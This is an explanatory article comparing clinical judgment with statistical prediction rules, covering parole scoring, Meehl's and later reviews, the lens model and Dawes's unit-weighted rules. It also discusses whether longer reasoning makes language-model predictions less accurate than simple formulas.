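# When longer reasoning makes AI predictions worse than simple statistical rules

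## Two ways to make a prediction

People can predict whether a student will pass, a patient will recover, or something else about a person in two ways. They can think over the facts and make a judgment, or they can put the facts into a fixed formula. Psychologists call the first method clinical prediction, even when no clinician is involved, and the second statistical or actuarial prediction. The best-known comparison of the two is a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that formulas nearly always did as well as experts or better.

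The question has come up again with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models now write out long reasoning before they answer. This helps a great deal in mathematics and programming, but on some prediction tasks it makes the answers less accurate, and they can be worse than those from a formula that a person could work out by hand.

### One prisoner, scored and considered

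Parole is one of the oldest examples. The sociologist Ernest Burgess was adding up factors for Illinois parolees in the 1920s, and in 1973 the federal parole board adopted a checklist called the Salient Factor Score. *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (U.S. Parole Commission, 2002) describes the score as an "actuarial device" with six items and a total from 0 to 10, where a higher total means a lower risk. *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005) reprints the worksheet, so anyone can score a case.

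Suppose a prisoner committed his current offense at 24, which earns him 2 points out of a possible 3. His two earlier convictions earn 1 out of 3, and his one earlier prison term, which lasted six months, earns 1 out of 2. He had been out of prison for eighteen months, less than the three years needed for another point. He gets 1 point because he was not on probation or parole. The last item gives credit only to people aged 41 or over, so he gets nothing for it. His total is 5, which makes him a fair risk. The arithmetic takes a minute, and two clerks with the same facts should get the same answer.

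Under the 2008 edition of the Department of Justice parole rules, the commissioners also consider the same man's file, including reports from prison staff, the investigation made before sentencing, any psychiatric examination, the views of the judge and prosecutor, and a statement from the victim. An examiner who reads all this might notice that both earlier offenses involved the same friend, that the friend has since moved away, and that the prisoner has finished a welding course. She might decide that 5 is too harsh, and the rules let her act on that judgment: "clinical evaluation of risk may override this predictive aid."

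Each fact used in either prediction, such as age, number of convictions or the welding course, is a *cue*. The outcome being predicted is the *criterion*, and somebody has to record it independently of the prediction. Maxfield and colleagues counted people as recidivists if, within two years of returning to the community, they had a new conviction, a new arrest with no outcome on file, or a revocation of their supervision. That criterion covers only what reached the FBI's records, which miss some crime.

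Outcomes need to be judged independently because people who judge their own predictions can favor them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, suspected a similar problem in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy. The psychiatric staff predicted which patients would improve, and a staff meeting later decided who had. This overlap probably made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate than they were.

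The examiner's view is a *clinical judgment*, a prediction that someone of any profession makes by weighing a case informally in their head. The worksheet is a *statistical rule*, a fixed formula, fitted to past outcomes or justified by them, that turns cues into a prediction. The examiner also used *configural reasoning*, which means she let the meaning of one cue (the convictions) depend on another (the friend). A plain sum would have given the convictions the same weight in every case.

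A formula can include configural reasoning, in which the effect of one fact depends on another, though many people think only experts can do this. On the age item of the Salient Factor Score, a 30-year-old with five prior commitments scores two points lower than one with three. The same difference doesn't change a 19-year-old's score, because everyone of that age or younger already scores zero on the item.

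### The data and the way of combining it

Meehl distinguished clinical from statistical prediction by how the data are combined, not by the kind of data. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses that Meehl allowed any kind of data, including interviews and life histories, as long as both methods used the same data. A formula can include an interviewer's impression of remorse if it is rated from 1 to 5, and a board member can weigh a test score in his head.

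Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces an example from Meehl that shows why the separation is worth making. Skilled readers of case files rated a number of fairly complex factors from an initial interview. A crude index of their ratings correlated 0.62 with the later progress of the cases that the researchers had used to build it, and 0.52 with the progress of 47 new cases. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.) The same readers also predicted progress directly from the same interviews, but those predictions had no validity, and the three readers did not agree with one another. Forty-seven cases is a small sample, but the results show fairly clearly that the readers could recognize the factors that mattered but could not combine them into a valid prediction.

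Data and the method of combining them are sometimes hard to separate. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) ask whether an overall impression of a case is a cue or already a combination of cues, and they concede that the answer is not always clear. Nearly every cue in a formula involved someone's judgment before it was entered.

As Recht explains, Meehl's question is also limited to problems with a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed set of data. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

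### What a language model does when it reasons

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model can go straight from the prisoner's file to an answer such as "35% risk", or it can first write a *chain of thought*, text in which it works through the problem. It might go over the convictions, then the friend, then the welding course, before giving a figure.

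The network does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a problem with many steps, such as a long multiplication, gets easier when the model can write down intermediate results and build on them. But everything the model writes also becomes part of the input for what comes next. If it has written three paragraphs about the welding course, those paragraphs are part of the input it uses to compute the final risk figure.

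*Reasoning effort* is the setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Developers usually offer named levels, such as low, medium and high, or a budget, which is a maximum number of tokens. For models without this setting, researchers create a similar contrast by telling the model either to answer immediately or to think step by step. None of these controls fixes the length exactly. A model on "high" will still write more about a puzzling case than an obvious one, and one company's "high" may differ from another's.

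A language model's prediction has features of both clinical judgment and a statistical rule. Recht calls any step-by-step procedure that a computer can run a mechanical rule, and calls a mechanical rule actuarial if it rests on rates of past outcomes. A language model is mechanical, but nobody has fitted it to the outcomes of past parolees, and it can weigh the same cue differently from one file to the next, as the examiner does. *Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026) places language models between clinical judgment and statistical rules because they are algorithmic like a formula but have a clinician's general knowledge and ability to give reasons for a single case.

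Those reasons may be unreliable. Laqueur and Copus used seven models to predict rearrest from parole hearings, and the best model's justifications did not reliably explain its own predictions. If a model describes a cue as decisive, that is therefore weak evidence that the cue determined the prediction. A better test is to change only that cue in the file and measure how much the prediction changes.

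### Measures of accuracy

All the comparisons in this field judge a predictor on many cases together. In Recht's notation, pᵢ is the prediction for person i, yᵢ is the outcome, and a scoring function S(pᵢ, yᵢ) grades how well they match. The predictor's overall score is the average of these grades over all N people. Root mean square error and the Brier score are both based on the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Correlation and AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measure how strongly predictions and outcomes are related across the whole group.

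| Measure | How it works | Better | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (r) | How closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | Higher | Predicted grades of 50, 60 and 70 against actual grades of 60, 70 and 80 give r = 1 |
| Root mean square error (RMSE) | Square each miss, average the squares, take the square root | Lower | Misses of 2, 2 and 10 points give √((4 + 4 + 100) / 3) = 6 |
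| Brier score | Average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) | Lower | Forecasts of 80% and 30%, when only the first event happens, give (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065 |
| AUC | Chance that a random person who had the outcome ranks above a random person who did not | Higher; 0.5 is guessing | An AUC of 0.73 means the right order in about 73 of 100 such pairs |

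The 0.73 figure for the Salient Factor Score comes from Maxfield and colleagues, who used a sample of 6,062 federal offenders but had to leave out about 15% of them, mostly people still in prison. It is much better than guessing but far from perfect prediction.

These measures can disagree. In the correlation example every prediction is 10 points too low, so a perfect r comes with an RMSE of 10. AUC has the same blind spot. If a model added 20 percentage points to everyone's risk, the order of the prisoners would not change and neither would the AUC, but the Brier score would usually get worse. The Brier score has a trap of its own, which is that it depends on how common the outcome is. Where a quarter of parolees fail, a forecaster who says "25%" about every one of them scores 0.1875 without telling any two people apart, and that beats the 0.25 that comes from always saying "50%". (For forecasts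 that give a range, researchers also check coverage, the share of outcomes that land inside it.)

### Three comparisons that people run together

The claims "reasoning makes the model worse" and "the model loses to a simple formula" come from different experiments, and either can be true without the other.

A researcher can measure the effect of longer reasoning by running the same model on the same cases with the same cues and changing only the reasoning effort. Suppose the RMSE for predicted exam grades is 12 when the model answers immediately and 14 when it reasons at length. If there are enough students and repeated runs to rule out luck, the extra reasoning caused the increase in error. This comparison doesn't show whether the model is more accurate than a simple rule. At either effort level, the model would be more accurate than a rule with an RMSE of 16 but less accurate than one with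 an RMSE of 10.

The researcher has to change the setting. Sorting a model's answers by length afterwards doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because models tend to write more about hard cases, which lead to bigger errors at any length. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that answers immediately has a similar flaw, because the two also differ in their training.

Comparing a model's predictions with those of a rule *given the same information* tests how well each combines that information. Dawes and colleagues give Meehl's two main conditions for such a comparison. Both sides must have exactly the same data, and the formula must not benefit from chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Researchers meet the second condition by testing the formula on new cases, fixing equal weights in advance, or using a very large sample. If the model then predicts less accurately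 than the rule, it has made poorer use of the same information. The result does not show whether long reasoning was the cause, because the model might have done just as badly without it.

The phrase "the same information" can also mislead, because it covers only the facts of the case. Beyond those facts, the rule relies on its fit to past outcomes, and the model relies on everything it learned in training, which may include the answers if the dataset is old and public.

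When the model *has more information than the rule*, the extra information can explain why the better-informed side wins, but not why it loses, as Grove and Meehl point out. In most of the human studies, the people had more information than the rule. In a Pennsylvania study that Dawes and colleagues describe, parole interviewers met the prisoners and also had their background files. None of their ratings correlated more than 0.06 with how parolees did over the next year. A rule with three cues (type of offense, number of convictions, and recent violations of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is still weak. The interviewers' low correlations may be partly because the follow-up covered only people the board had released, almost always on the interviewer's own recommendation, so the prisoners they had rated worst were mostly left out.

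A win for the side with more information is much harder to interpret. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The doctor may have combined the evidence better, or may have seen things at the bedside that the system could not take in. By 1991 a new version, APACHE-III, was better than such doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave the hospital.

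The parole experiment by Laqueur and Copus belongs with these harder cases. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, read transcripts of 113 parole hearings and predicted rearrest better than a statistical model they had trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. That result is relevant to a parole board choosing between the two systems as they stand, though 113 hearings is a small sample. It is little evidence of which system combines information better, because only GPT-5 had the transcripts, and the statistical model used administrative records that may not have come up at the hearings. Grove and Meehl excluded studies from their review when each side had information the other lacked. A cleaner test would give GPT-5 only the 91 variables, or turn the transcripts into variables and add them to the statistical model.

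## What seventy years of comparisons between experts and formulas found

### Burgess and the Illinois parolees

The earliest comparison in Meehl's book comes from Ernest Burgess's work on parole. For a report published in 1928, Burgess took the files of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and scored each man 1 or 0 on 21 factors, such as type of offense, work record and father's nationality. *Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) explains that a man scored 1 on a factor if men in his category had violated parole at a lower rate than the average. At Joliet, one of the three prisons, the average violation rate was 28.4%. Men who had worked regularly before prison (12.2%) or irregularly (24.3%) therefore scored 1 for work record, while men with a record of casual work (30.3%) or no work (44.4%) scored 0.

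*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the results for 1,000 of the men. Of the 68 who scored 16 or more, one violated parole. Of the 25 who scored between two and four, 19 did. Between those two groups, the violation rate rose with each step down in score.

Two prison psychiatrists had also sorted prisoners into likely successes, likely violators and doubtful cases. (Grove and Meehl mention three psychiatrists, but Meehl's book and Recht both give figures for two.) Meehl and Recht report different hit rates for Burgess's score because they use different cutoffs, as the table in Schuessler's article shows. Recht counts a man as a predicted success if he scored ten or more, while Meehl's figures fit a cutoff of seven.

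| Who predicted | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, line at 7 | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's score, line at 10 | 86% | 51% |

With the cutoff at ten, the score did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both counts. It also covered every man, while the psychiatrists could set aside the doubtful cases, which were probably the hardest. The first psychiatrist's 30% is very low. If his prisoners violated parole about as often as the Joliet men, he would have been right about 28% of the time by picking names at random.

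Burgess had an advantage over the psychiatrists because he set his score's points using the outcomes of the same men he then scored. Grove and Meehl considered this harmless in such a large sample. The sample's size does make a lucky fit less likely, but it doesn't show how well the score would work in later years, and the later tests that Schuessler describes were discouraging. One researcher built a similar table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934. When he applied it to prisoners released over the next six months, violation rates no longer rose steadily from the low-risk to the high-risk groups. In Illinois, parolees of 1939 and 1940 violated parole less often than the state's 1938 table predicted, at every level of the score. Across 22 published tables, the average reduction in errors was only 16% compared with predicting the most common outcome for everyone.

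In 1934 another researcher asked several prisoners for their hunches about 150 fellow inmates. By 1950 the outcomes of 110 of these men were known. The hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and neither was much more accurate than predicting from the overall rate alone.

### Meehl's twenty studies

By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 studies comparing experts with formulas, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its statistics had exaggerated the experts' success.

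Pollock reproduces Meehl's account of a typical study, which followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation that researchers had fitted to an earlier group. Five counselors, four of whom had doctorates, predicted the same students' grades. They had the same two numbers, several more test scores, an eight-page form the student had filled out, and an interview. The extra information gave them no visible advantage. For the women, the equation's predictions correlated 0.70 with actual grades and the counselors' predictions 0.69. For the men, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.35. Meehl saw no significant difference between the methods, though Grove and Meehl later called the men's result significant. With only 73 men, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

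The gap was much wider in the 1941 study of electroshock therapy, even though its way of judging improvement probably favored the psychiatrists. The formula was a 30-item scale that a researcher had weighted by judgment, guided by earlier studies. Grove and Meehl give the hit rates for each of five outcomes, from full remission to no improvement. Over all 343 patients, these work out to about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. Many of the items were clinical impressions, including whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". Like the readers of case files in Meehl's other example, the psychiatric staff could supply useful cues even though their overall predictions were poor.

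Meehl was more cautious about these results than many people who cite him. Nearly all the studies predicted success in school or training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Some of the formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers tested them on the same cases they used to set the weights. Meehl also wondered how much anyone could conclude from the guesses of "an otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician". Few of the studies reported each clinician's accuracy separately, so an outstanding clinician could have gone unnoticed.

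### Reading a personality profile

Critics could say that clinical psychologists were not trained to predict grades or parole outcomes. In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a test on a task they were trained for, interpreting the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). The MMPI is a long questionnaire that produces a profile of scores on a set of scales. Many psychologists thought that interpreting a profile required configural reasoning, which means reading each scale in light of the others.

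Goldberg asked experienced psychologists and novices to decide from the profiles whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. He compared their answers with those of a very large number of formulas. One formula, which simply added three of the scales and subtracted two others, was more accurate than even the best psychologist.

Grove and Meehl found that configural formulas had a larger advantage over clinicians than other formulas did, but almost all of the difference came from Goldberg's study, which contributed a disproportionate number of comparisons. Without that study, the difference was about two percentage points in the hit rate.

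### The large reviews

After Meehl's book, researchers ran many more comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior. The studies contained 617 separate comparisons on subjects including medical diagnoses, violence and bankruptcy of firms. The people making the predictions ranged from those with no experience to highly trained medical specialists.

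The reviewers counted a study as a win only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as a hit rate of 60% against 50%, or a correlation of 0.57 against 0.50. By that standard, in an early count that Grove and Meehl published in 1996, the formulas won 64 studies, the experts won 8 and 64 were ties. Recht takes almost the same shares from the final version, with the formulas winning 46%, the experts winning just under 6% and 48% ending in ties. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. These figures vary somewhat with the method of analysis, and the formulas' share of wins ranged from 33% to 47%.

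If experts and formulas were equally good, each would have won about the same number of times. Grove and Meehl looked for a common factor in the experts' eight wins, such as field or profession, and found none. They suspected that the experts won these through a mixture of luck and extra information. The experts' experience and years of training made little or no difference to how they compared with the formulas.

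A second review, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered predictions by mental health practitioners. Recht reports that of 48 comparisons, 52% favored the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favored the clinicians. Using a formula improved accuracy by 13% on average. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had covered separate ones.

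In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) reviewed 17 studies, with 25 separate samples, of hiring and university admissions, where interviewers and committees usually form an overall impression of each applicant. They matched the information available to the experts and the formulas as closely as they could, and where an exact match was impossible, they let the experts have more. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

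| What they predicted | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formulas' correlation was more than 50% higher than the experts'. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so the formulas accounted for only about 19% of the differences in job performance and the experts for about 8%.

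Some of the smaller gaps may not be real. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas fitting chance patterns in the original sample, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, although the experts did not predict either one better. The last row of the table also depends on expert predictions for only 161 students. In one of the studies behind that row, faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with the achievement of 38 students, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

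### More information and more confidence

A 1965 experiment by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp helps explain why extra information helped the experts so little. Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and students one man's case history in installments. After each installment, they answered the same questions about him and rated their confidence. As they read more, they became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

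This was a single case, and another man's history might have been more revealing. But the result is a warning against using an expert's confidence to decide when to trust the expert over a formula. The counselor who has read the eight-page form and done the interview will feel that she knows the student, and she may be no better at predicting his grades than she was before. (The parallel with a language model that reasons for longer is loose, since Oskamp's readers were getting new facts and the model is going over the old ones.)

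### Objections to the record

Experts and formulas tied in almost half of the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, so it is misleading to say that formulas nearly always beat experts. Meehl claimed only that they nearly always do at least as well. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count in the formula's favor because formulas are usually cheaper. That is a good reason to use an existing formula, but it doesn't show that the formula predicts better. The argument is also weaker when building the formula would first require collecting years of outcomes. However, experts might have lost some of the ties if they had not had extra information.

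Critics also point out that the average margin is modest. For any one patient or prisoner, a 10% gain in accuracy will rarely change the prediction. The gain matters more to an institution that makes the same decision hundreds of times. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires 30% of its applicants and its managers combine test and interview results in their heads, it loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that those results could have brought.

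A more serious objection is that the experiments may have been unfair to the experts because they may not have reproduced the natural conditions of clinical judgment. The statistician Cosma Shalizi raises this possibility in a notebook, *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004). Shalizi has trouble reconciling the results with other research in which people judge well using quick rules of thumb, as long as the problems are presented in a familiar form. The objection is somewhat persuasive for Goldberg's study, because a psychologist would normally meet the patient as well as read the profile. It is less persuasive for the Minnesota study, in which the counselors interviewed students much as they normally would, and for the hiring studies, in which the experts knew the jobs and the organizations.

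Grove and Meehl found no study in which the formula had more data than the expert. However, experts at work can also choose what to find out next, and a study in which they receive a finished file doesn't measure how well they do this.

Experts do outperform formulas in some fields. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies of predictions made in the first 24 hours after admission and found that doctors predicted deaths better than scoring systems did, though both were only moderately accurate. The doctors' diagnostic odds ratio, which is higher the better a predictor separates patients who die from those who survive, was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08). This seems to conflict with the statement in Shalizi's notebook that there are no known cases of clinicians reliably outperforming formulas. As in the APACHE-II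 study, the doctors may have done better because they could see the patients.

In medical diagnosis, too, rules have seldom been clearly better than doctors. Often the two differ mainly in how readily they call a patient sick, so one misses fewer cases and the other raises fewer false alarms.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started on opposite sides of this dispute. Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions very quickly. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting experts. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice and good feedback.

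Petersen's *Clinical Judgment Versus Algorithmic Prediction* gives examples from Kahneman's later writing. Chess and firefighting meet the conditions, but picking stocks does not. Anesthesiologists often learn quickly how their actions affected the patient, while radiologists get little good feedback on whether they read a scan correctly. The conditions can also hold for some of a person's tasks and not others. A therapist who has spent thousands of hours with clients may be good at sensing what a client is about to say but bad at predicting how the client will do in the long run.

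Parole commissioners are poorly placed both to predict whether a man will return to crime and to learn from their predictions. Much depends on what happens after his release, and the commissioners learn the outcome long afterwards, if at all. They never find out how the men they kept in prison would have behaved.

An expert who meets both conditions has real skill, but might still lose to a formula that uses the same cues. The expert might also beat the formula, particularly when they notice something it leaves out, such as a broken leg when predicting whether a man who normally goes to the movies every Friday will go this week.

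### Questions without a recorded answer

All these comparisons depend on a recorded outcome, and much of what experts do produces none. A psychiatrist may have to work out why a treatment has stopped helping, or what to ask a patient who has gone silent, and there is no list of possible answers to score. Petersen argues that people are better than formulas at developing theories and dealing with unfamiliar problems, among other things, but the comparisons since 1928 cannot show whether this is true. Recht also argues that scoring predictions by their average success makes a rule that uses past averages almost certain to win.

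Even simple outcomes can go unrecorded. Employers do not learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed, and Kuncel and colleagues had too little data to correct for this. They think a correction would have widened the formulas' lead.

Vold described a similar gap in the early parole records. One researcher had collected official reports on 38,593 parolees from eighteen states, found that only 17.4% were reported as violators, and inferred that about 80% of parolees became law-abiding citizens. Vold called this conclusion "utterly unwarranted", because a man could change his name or leave the state and the authorities would never hear of his later crimes. When Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck traced 510 men who had left a Massachusetts reformatory, they found that 80% had not reformed five to fifteen years later. The two groups were different, so poor records don't explain the whole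 gap between the figures. But Burgess's score, like the psychiatrists' forecasts, could be checked only against recorded violations.

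## Why a simple weighted sum is hard to beat

Formulas rarely lose to experts in these comparisons, and the lens model equation partly explains why. Psychologists developed it in the 1960s to separate the reasons a judge can be inaccurate. Its name comes from Egon Brunswik's idea that a person sees an outcome only through a set of cues, as if through a lens.

### The parts of a judge's accuracy

Suppose a counselor predicts the grades of several hundred students from the same few cues. A researcher can then fit two weighted sums of those cues. One comes as close as possible to the students' actual grades, and the other comes as close as possible to the counselor's predictions. In the form that Goldberg used in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the equation is:

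r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | The counselor's accuracy: the correlation between her predictions and the grades | To be found |
| Re | How closely the best weighted sum follows the grades | 0.70 |
| Rs | How closely a weighted sum follows the counselor's predictions | 0.75 |
| G | The correlation between the two sums, which is high if her usual weights are about right | 0.85 |
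| C | The correlation between what the two sums miss, which is positive if she departs from her usual weights in the right cases | 0.05 |

With these values, the first part of the equation is 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.75, or 0.446. The second part is 0.05 × 0.714 × 0.661, or 0.024. The counselor's accuracy is therefore 0.47.

Suppose the college replaces her with the weighted sum that the researcher fitted to her own predictions. This sum, called a *model of the judge*, always gives each cue the weight she usually gives it, so Rs becomes 1 and the second part of the equation disappears. Its accuracy is G × Re, or 0.595. The sum fitted to the grades reaches 0.70. A little over half of the counselor's shortfall from 0.70 comes from departing from her usual weights, and the rest comes from having the wrong weights.

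Some of those departures may be good. If she reads a low test score differently when a student has a full-time job, she is using configural reasoning, which raises C when it is correct. To beat her own model, she has to gain more accuracy from such insights than she loses by being hard to predict. The loss is 0.595 × (1 − 0.75), or 0.149, and the gain is C × 0.472, so C has to be more than about 0.31. She would need a C of more than 0.54 to beat the sum fitted to the grades.

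Researchers often call Rs "consistency," which is slightly misleading because a counselor who applied a complicated rule the same way every time would still have an Rs below 1. A plain sum could not reproduce her predictions. Tiredness and boredom also lower Rs, but they are unrelated to students' grades, so they cannot raise C.

The example's made-up values are close to real ones. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) averaged the results of 259 prediction tasks from 78 papers. Mean accuracy was 0.55, with Re at 0.79, Rs at 0.80, G at 0.81 and C at only 0.05. Most were laboratory tasks with two or three cues. Where a paper gave no value for C, they assumed it was zero, so the average for C may be too low. In the 27 tasks that used experts, C averaged 0.17. With the experts' other averages, the break-even point for C is about 0.23.

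### Replacing judges with their own models

Goldberg tested models of the judge on 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated the MMPI profiles of 861 patients from least to most psychotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scale scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. The models were more accurate than 86% of the psychologists they were fitted to, but the improvement was small. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models. The psychologists' C averaged 0.08, and they would have needed about 0.13 to match their models' accuracy.

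Even when Goldberg fitted the models to only about 86 profiles and tested them on the remaining 775, they won 72% of the comparisons.

He also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, slightly higher than the 0.33 for a model fitted to it. Averaging cancels out much of the random variation in the ratings but keeps any configural insight the psychologists share, so a model has little left to correct. However, averaging requires all 29 psychologists to read every profile.

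Karelaia and Hogarth's averages suggest that modeling would raise accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64, but they calculated the second figure from G and Re and did not test the models on new cases. The gain was only 0.01 for experts, compared with 0.11 for novices. This difference is uncertain because, according to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and similar problems, which can distort comparisons between groups of studies.

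When the psychologist Robyn Dawes wrote *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he knew of one published exception to the success of such models. In a 1976 study, 43 loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and tried to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, and the models of their judgments 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and refitted the models, and 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

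### Weights drawn at random

Dawes once believed that the models worked because judges follow sound principles unreliably, and the model recovers those principles. If that were the reason, a judge's weights should be better than arbitrary ones. To check this, he asked a research assistant to build rules with random weights, as described in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972). The assistant fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favor. The assistant then drew the size of each weight from a bell curve, making 10,000 rules for each set of data.

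On average, the random rules did about as well as the models of the judges, and in some cases much better. "I was wrong," Dawes wrote of his earlier explanation. He and a colleague, Corrigan, published the full results in 1974, and his 1979 article reprints the correlations:

| Prediction task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
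|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

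Regression, the standard way to fit a weighted sum, finds the weights that make the sum best match known outcomes. Dawes calls a rule with these weights proper, and a rule improper if its weights come from somewhere else, such as a judge, a random draw or a decision to weight all the cues equally.

A *unit-weighted rule* puts the cues on a common scale and adds them with equal weights and the correct signs. It beat the models of the judges in all five tasks. Part of this result is mathematically necessary, because random weights average out to equal weights, and an equally weighted sum of useful cues has to correlate better with the outcome than the typical randomly weighted one.

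The common scale matters. Dawes compares an applicant to graduate school who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would let the test decide everything. But the scores of realistic applicants run from about 500 to 800, and their grades from 3.0 to 4.0. The first applicant leads by 23% of the range on the test and trails by 40% of the range on grades, so with equal weights the second applicant comes out ahead. (Researchers usually divide by the standard deviation instead of the range.)

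Dawes's favorite unit-weighted rule predicts how happy couples are by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Among 27 people at Oregon who kept count, the difference correlated 0.40 with their self-rated happiness, although neither count significantly predicted it alone.

The table has some weaknesses. The judges who predicted grades were students, not admissions officers, and the 0.19 for the admissions committee rests on only 23 applicants. All the figures are also correlations, so they show only how well a rule ranks people. Critics objected that some mistakes do more harm than others, and Dawes replied that most such decisions are comparative, because a department with ten places needs only the ten best applicants. That is a fair answer for admissions, but a parole board that wants to know whether a prisoner's risk is 20% or 40% needs past outcomes as well as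 a unit-weighted sum, to find out how often people with each total went on to offend.

### Why the weights matter so little

To see how wrong weights affect a rule's accuracy, suppose a test correlates 0.6 with later grades, an interview rating correlates 0.3, and the two are uncorrelated with each other. If both are on a common scale, a rule that weights the test by a and the interview by b has an accuracy (its correlation with later grades) of (0.6a + 0.3b) / √(a² + b²).

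| Weight on test | Weight on interview | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.21 |

The best weights are 2 for the test and 1 for the interview. Equal weights give the interview twice as much influence, relative to the test, as it should have, but they lower the correlation with the outcome only from 0.67 to 0.64. The drop is small because both sums go up when either cue goes up, so they rank most students in a similar order. The correlation between the two sums, which is G in the lens model equation, is 0.95, and 0.95 × 0.67 is 0.64.

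Decision theorists call this a flat maximum because accuracy changes very little near the best weights. Larger errors can still matter, though. Giving the interview the wrong sign lowers accuracy to 0.21, which is much worse than ignoring the interview. This is why the research assistant chose the sizes of the weights at random but not their signs.

Real cues are often positively correlated, which makes the weights matter even less. If one rule gives the test twice the weight of the interview and another does the reverse, their predictions correlate 0.80 when the cues are uncorrelated and 0.93 when the cues correlate 0.5. The weights matter more when the cues are negatively correlated.

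### The cost of estimating weights

If the best weights are only slightly better than equal ones, a small error in estimating them can cancel the advantage. Regression chooses the weights that best fit the sample, including any patterns the sample contains by chance. The interview rating, for example, has a true correlation of 0.3, but in a sample of 20 students the observed correlation will be negative about one time in ten, which would give the cue the wrong sign. A unit-weighted rule has a small built-in error, but that error does not depend on which students are in the sample.

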